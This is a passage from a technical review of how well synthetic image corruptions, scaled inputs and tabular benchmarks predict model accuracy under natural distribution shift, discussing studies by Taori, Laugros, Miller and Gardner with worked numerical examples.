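No synthetic shift correlated highly with all seven natural shifts. Saved brightness was the best predictor for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only 31% of the variance, and 0.16 for under 3%. Accuracy under attacks was the best predictor of accuracy on neighbouring frames, but it did not predict accuracy on ImageNetV2.

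Networks that handled contrast changes well tended to do badly on neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks probably explain this, because they did well on neighbouring frames, but Taori and colleagues report that they lost robustness to contrast changes.

The correlation for brightness on ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11 when the images weren't saved to a file first. JPEG compression can affect accuracy, and the code for the two versions of the corruption may also differ. Someone choosing a synthetic test to predict accuracy under natural shift would need to specify how the test is implemented, including the file format.

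Training on a corruption that predicts accuracy under natural shift does not bring the improvement that the correlation seems to suggest. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, and one trained on contrast changes had −0.42, compared with −0.36 for the baseline. The contrast training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 72.0%. Another network, trained on changes of colour saturation, lost only 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for a baseline, but it lost 18 points on neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the baseline. Brightness results may predict results on new photographs because some third factor, such as more varied training data, improves both.

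If a study ignores ordinary accuracy, accuracy under synthetic shift can seem to predict accuracy under natural shift far better than it does. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video and accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They think the results likely differ because the earlier study didn't fully account for better networks doing better on everything, and because it used less carefully cleaned video.

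This evidence applies to scaled inputs only by analogy, because the saved brightness and contrast corruptions stay within the valid pixel range, while scaling by 255 goes far beyond it. There is no obvious reason why such extreme scaling should predict accuracy under natural shift better than the milder corruptions do, but these correlations don't test whether it does.

### Choosing a better set of corruptions

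Average accuracy over dozens of corruptions may be a poor predictor of accuracy under natural shift because the set of corruptions is unbalanced. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for rules for choosing a more predictive set. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training a network on one makes it more robust to the other.

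Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 80%, a gain of 30 points, and training on noise raises it to 65%, which is 0.5 of that gain. Under noise, the clean network keeps 40% of its accuracy. Training on noise raises this to 80%, a gain of 40 points, and training on blur raises it to 52%, which is 0.3 of that gain. The overlap between blur and noise is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

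A clustering algorithm then sorted the corruptions into six categories by their overlaps. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues tested 21 ImageNet networks. Across the networks, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories.

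For each of six designs, they drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions, with equal numbers from every category included. For each set, they calculated the correlation, across the 21 networks, between the average drop in accuracy on the corruptions and the drop on natural images. The table gives averages over five natural test sets.

| Corruptions in the set | Categories covered | Average correlation |
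|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

The correlation rose when the synthetic test covered more categories and when it included more corruptions from each. Replacing corruptions in the sets of 12 so that some categories dominated lowered it from 0.740 to as little as 0.680. A plausible reason is that a natural shift changes background, resolution, viewpoint and lighting at once. Changes of brightness and contrast both belong to the lighting category, so a test that only scaled images would presumably cover one of the six categories, fewer than even the least predictive design in the table.

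The improvement on existing benchmarks was modest. The sets of 18 had an average correlation of 0.748, and the better of two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had 0.702. The results differed a great deal between the natural test sets. (ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings.)

| Natural test set | New sets of 18 | Better of the two established benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 |
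| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.920 |

Correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 need not contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2, because the two studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy. In the example with halved odds, a network with an ordinary accuracy of 60% loses 17 points and one with 90% loses 8, although both lie exactly on the line. More accurate networks can therefore lose less under both synthetic and natural shift, which makes the two losses correlate even if no network has any effective robustness.

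They say they checked that their networks had comparable ordinary accuracies. But three of the descriptions in their list match networks that Taori and colleagues measured at 62% (an adversarially trained ResNet-50), 70% (a ResNet-18) and 84% (a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs). Some of the correlation probably comes from this spread in accuracy. The comparison between designs is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because every design used the same 21 networks.

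The study therefore qualifies the negative result but doesn't overturn it. Taori and colleagues had said that their averages didn't rule out better predictions from particular corruptions. Laugros and colleagues show that the choice of corruptions matters, but they don't show that a well-chosen set predicts effective robustness. With 21 networks, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a gain of 0.05 could easily depend on which networks they included.

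Choosing corruptions because they match known natural shifts also risks selecting some that match by chance. The best of 1,000 independent benchmarks unrelated to a natural shift would still reach a correlation of about 0.64 across 21 networks by luck. Laugros and colleagues were more careful than this, since they formed their categories without using natural images and reported averages over many random sets. But they report the improvement on the same five natural test sets that supported their three rules. A stricter check would apply the rules, unchanged, to a natural shift that was not used to find them.

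### Where accuracy follows a line

Effective robustness is measured from a line, and in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely such a line exists. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and put the accuracies on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale but based on the normal distribution. The table gives the share of variance that a straight line explained.

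| Ordinary data | Shifted data | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 44% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 98.4% |

This regularity makes it easy to overrate a synthetic test. Accuracy in fog and accuracy on new photographs both follow ordinary accuracy so closely that, if these figures held for one set of models, the correlation between the two would have to be at least 0.98. Accuracy in fog would then predict accuracy on new photographs very well, but so would accuracy on the ordinary test set. A synthetic test is useful only if it predicts how far a model's accuracy on new photographs is from the line.

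The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can also fail to hold. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data, models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

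Miller and colleagues partly explained why Gaussian noise weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, the variance explained by the linear fit rose from 44% to 93%.

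They had predicted this from a simple model, which also has a consequence for scaled inputs. Imagine two classes as round Gaussian clouds centred on opposite sides of zero, and a linear classifier whose boundary passes through zero. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by a and the width of the clouds by g, and it may also move the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions, the two accuracies then satisfy approximately

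Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. Multiplying every input by ten makes both a and g equal to 10 and moves nothing at random. The slope is therefore 1, and accuracy doesn't change at all.

The result depends on whether the data are centred on zero. If a classifier uses a single measurement with a mean of 1 in one class and 3 in the other, a standard deviation of 1 in both, and a cut-off at 2, its accuracy is 84.1%. Multiplying the measurements by ten moves the means to 10 and 30 and the standard deviation to 10, while the cut-off stays at 2. The classifier now gets 99.7% of the upper class right but only 21.2% of the lower one, an average of 60.5%. If the tester first subtracts the overall mean, so that the class means are −1 and 1 and the cut-off is 0, scaling by ten leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy on a scaled test set can therefore fall by 24 points or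 stay the same depending on whether the data are centred before scaling, which has nothing to do with how well the classifier would perform on new patients.

Pretraining on other data can move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different line, losing less accuracy on newly collected photographs. Two versions of CLIP lay slightly above the usual line. Networks trained further on CIFAR-10 returned to the usual line, but networks given similar training on wildlife photographs lay on a separate one. These results date from 2021, and the earlier study by Taori and colleagues included no CLIP model, so neither provides much evidence about the far larger pretrained models that came later.

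### Records whose labels change

Tabular data, such as patient records, can shift in ways that image corruptions don't imitate. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural shift, in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. A well-tuned baseline lost 6.3 points of accuracy when predicting deaths in intensive care among patients with a type of insurance that wasn't in the training data. The baseline lost 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly at schools that weren't in the training data.

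Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81. This resembles the results on images, but it is less useful for choosing a model because it pools all 15 tasks. Much of the correlation may only reflect that tasks that are easy before a shift tend to be easy after it. None of the 19 methods consistently beat standard decision-tree ensembles. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but they did so by lowering ordinary accuracy rather than raising shifted accuracy.

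The gap depended strongly on how much the proportion of each label changed. Together with ordinary accuracy, that change explained 99% of the variance in shifted accuracy. For example, a model that predicts survival for everyone would be 90% accurate in a hospital where 10% of patients die and 80% accurate where 20% die, whatever the patients' measurements. A scaled test set keeps every patient's original label, so the proportions can't change, and it leaves out the factor most closely tied to natural losses of accuracy in these tasks.

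The relation between measurements and labels, P(Y|X), can change as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. Where these changes were strong, accuracy on shifted data was no longer linearly related to ordinary accuracy. Gardner and colleagues, however, found no clear relation between changes in P(Y|X) and the size of the accuracy gap. The two studies used different data, and Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which strong baselines showed a significant gap, so how much these changes matter probably depends on the collection of tasks.

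A change in P(Y|X) can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one patient in five has a warning sign in the blood. In the first hospital, 70% of patients with the sign die, and 5% of the others. A model that predicts death for everyone with the sign and survival for everyone else is 90% accurate, and one that predicts survival for all patients is 82% accurate. A second hospital has identical patients but a new treatment, which cuts the death rate among those with the sign to 30%. The first model is now 82% accurate and the second 90%. A detector that uses only the patients' measurements cannot detect this change, because the distribution of measurements is the same in both hospitals. A scaled test set made from the first hospital's records would not reveal it either, because those records contain neither the treatment nor its effect on survival.
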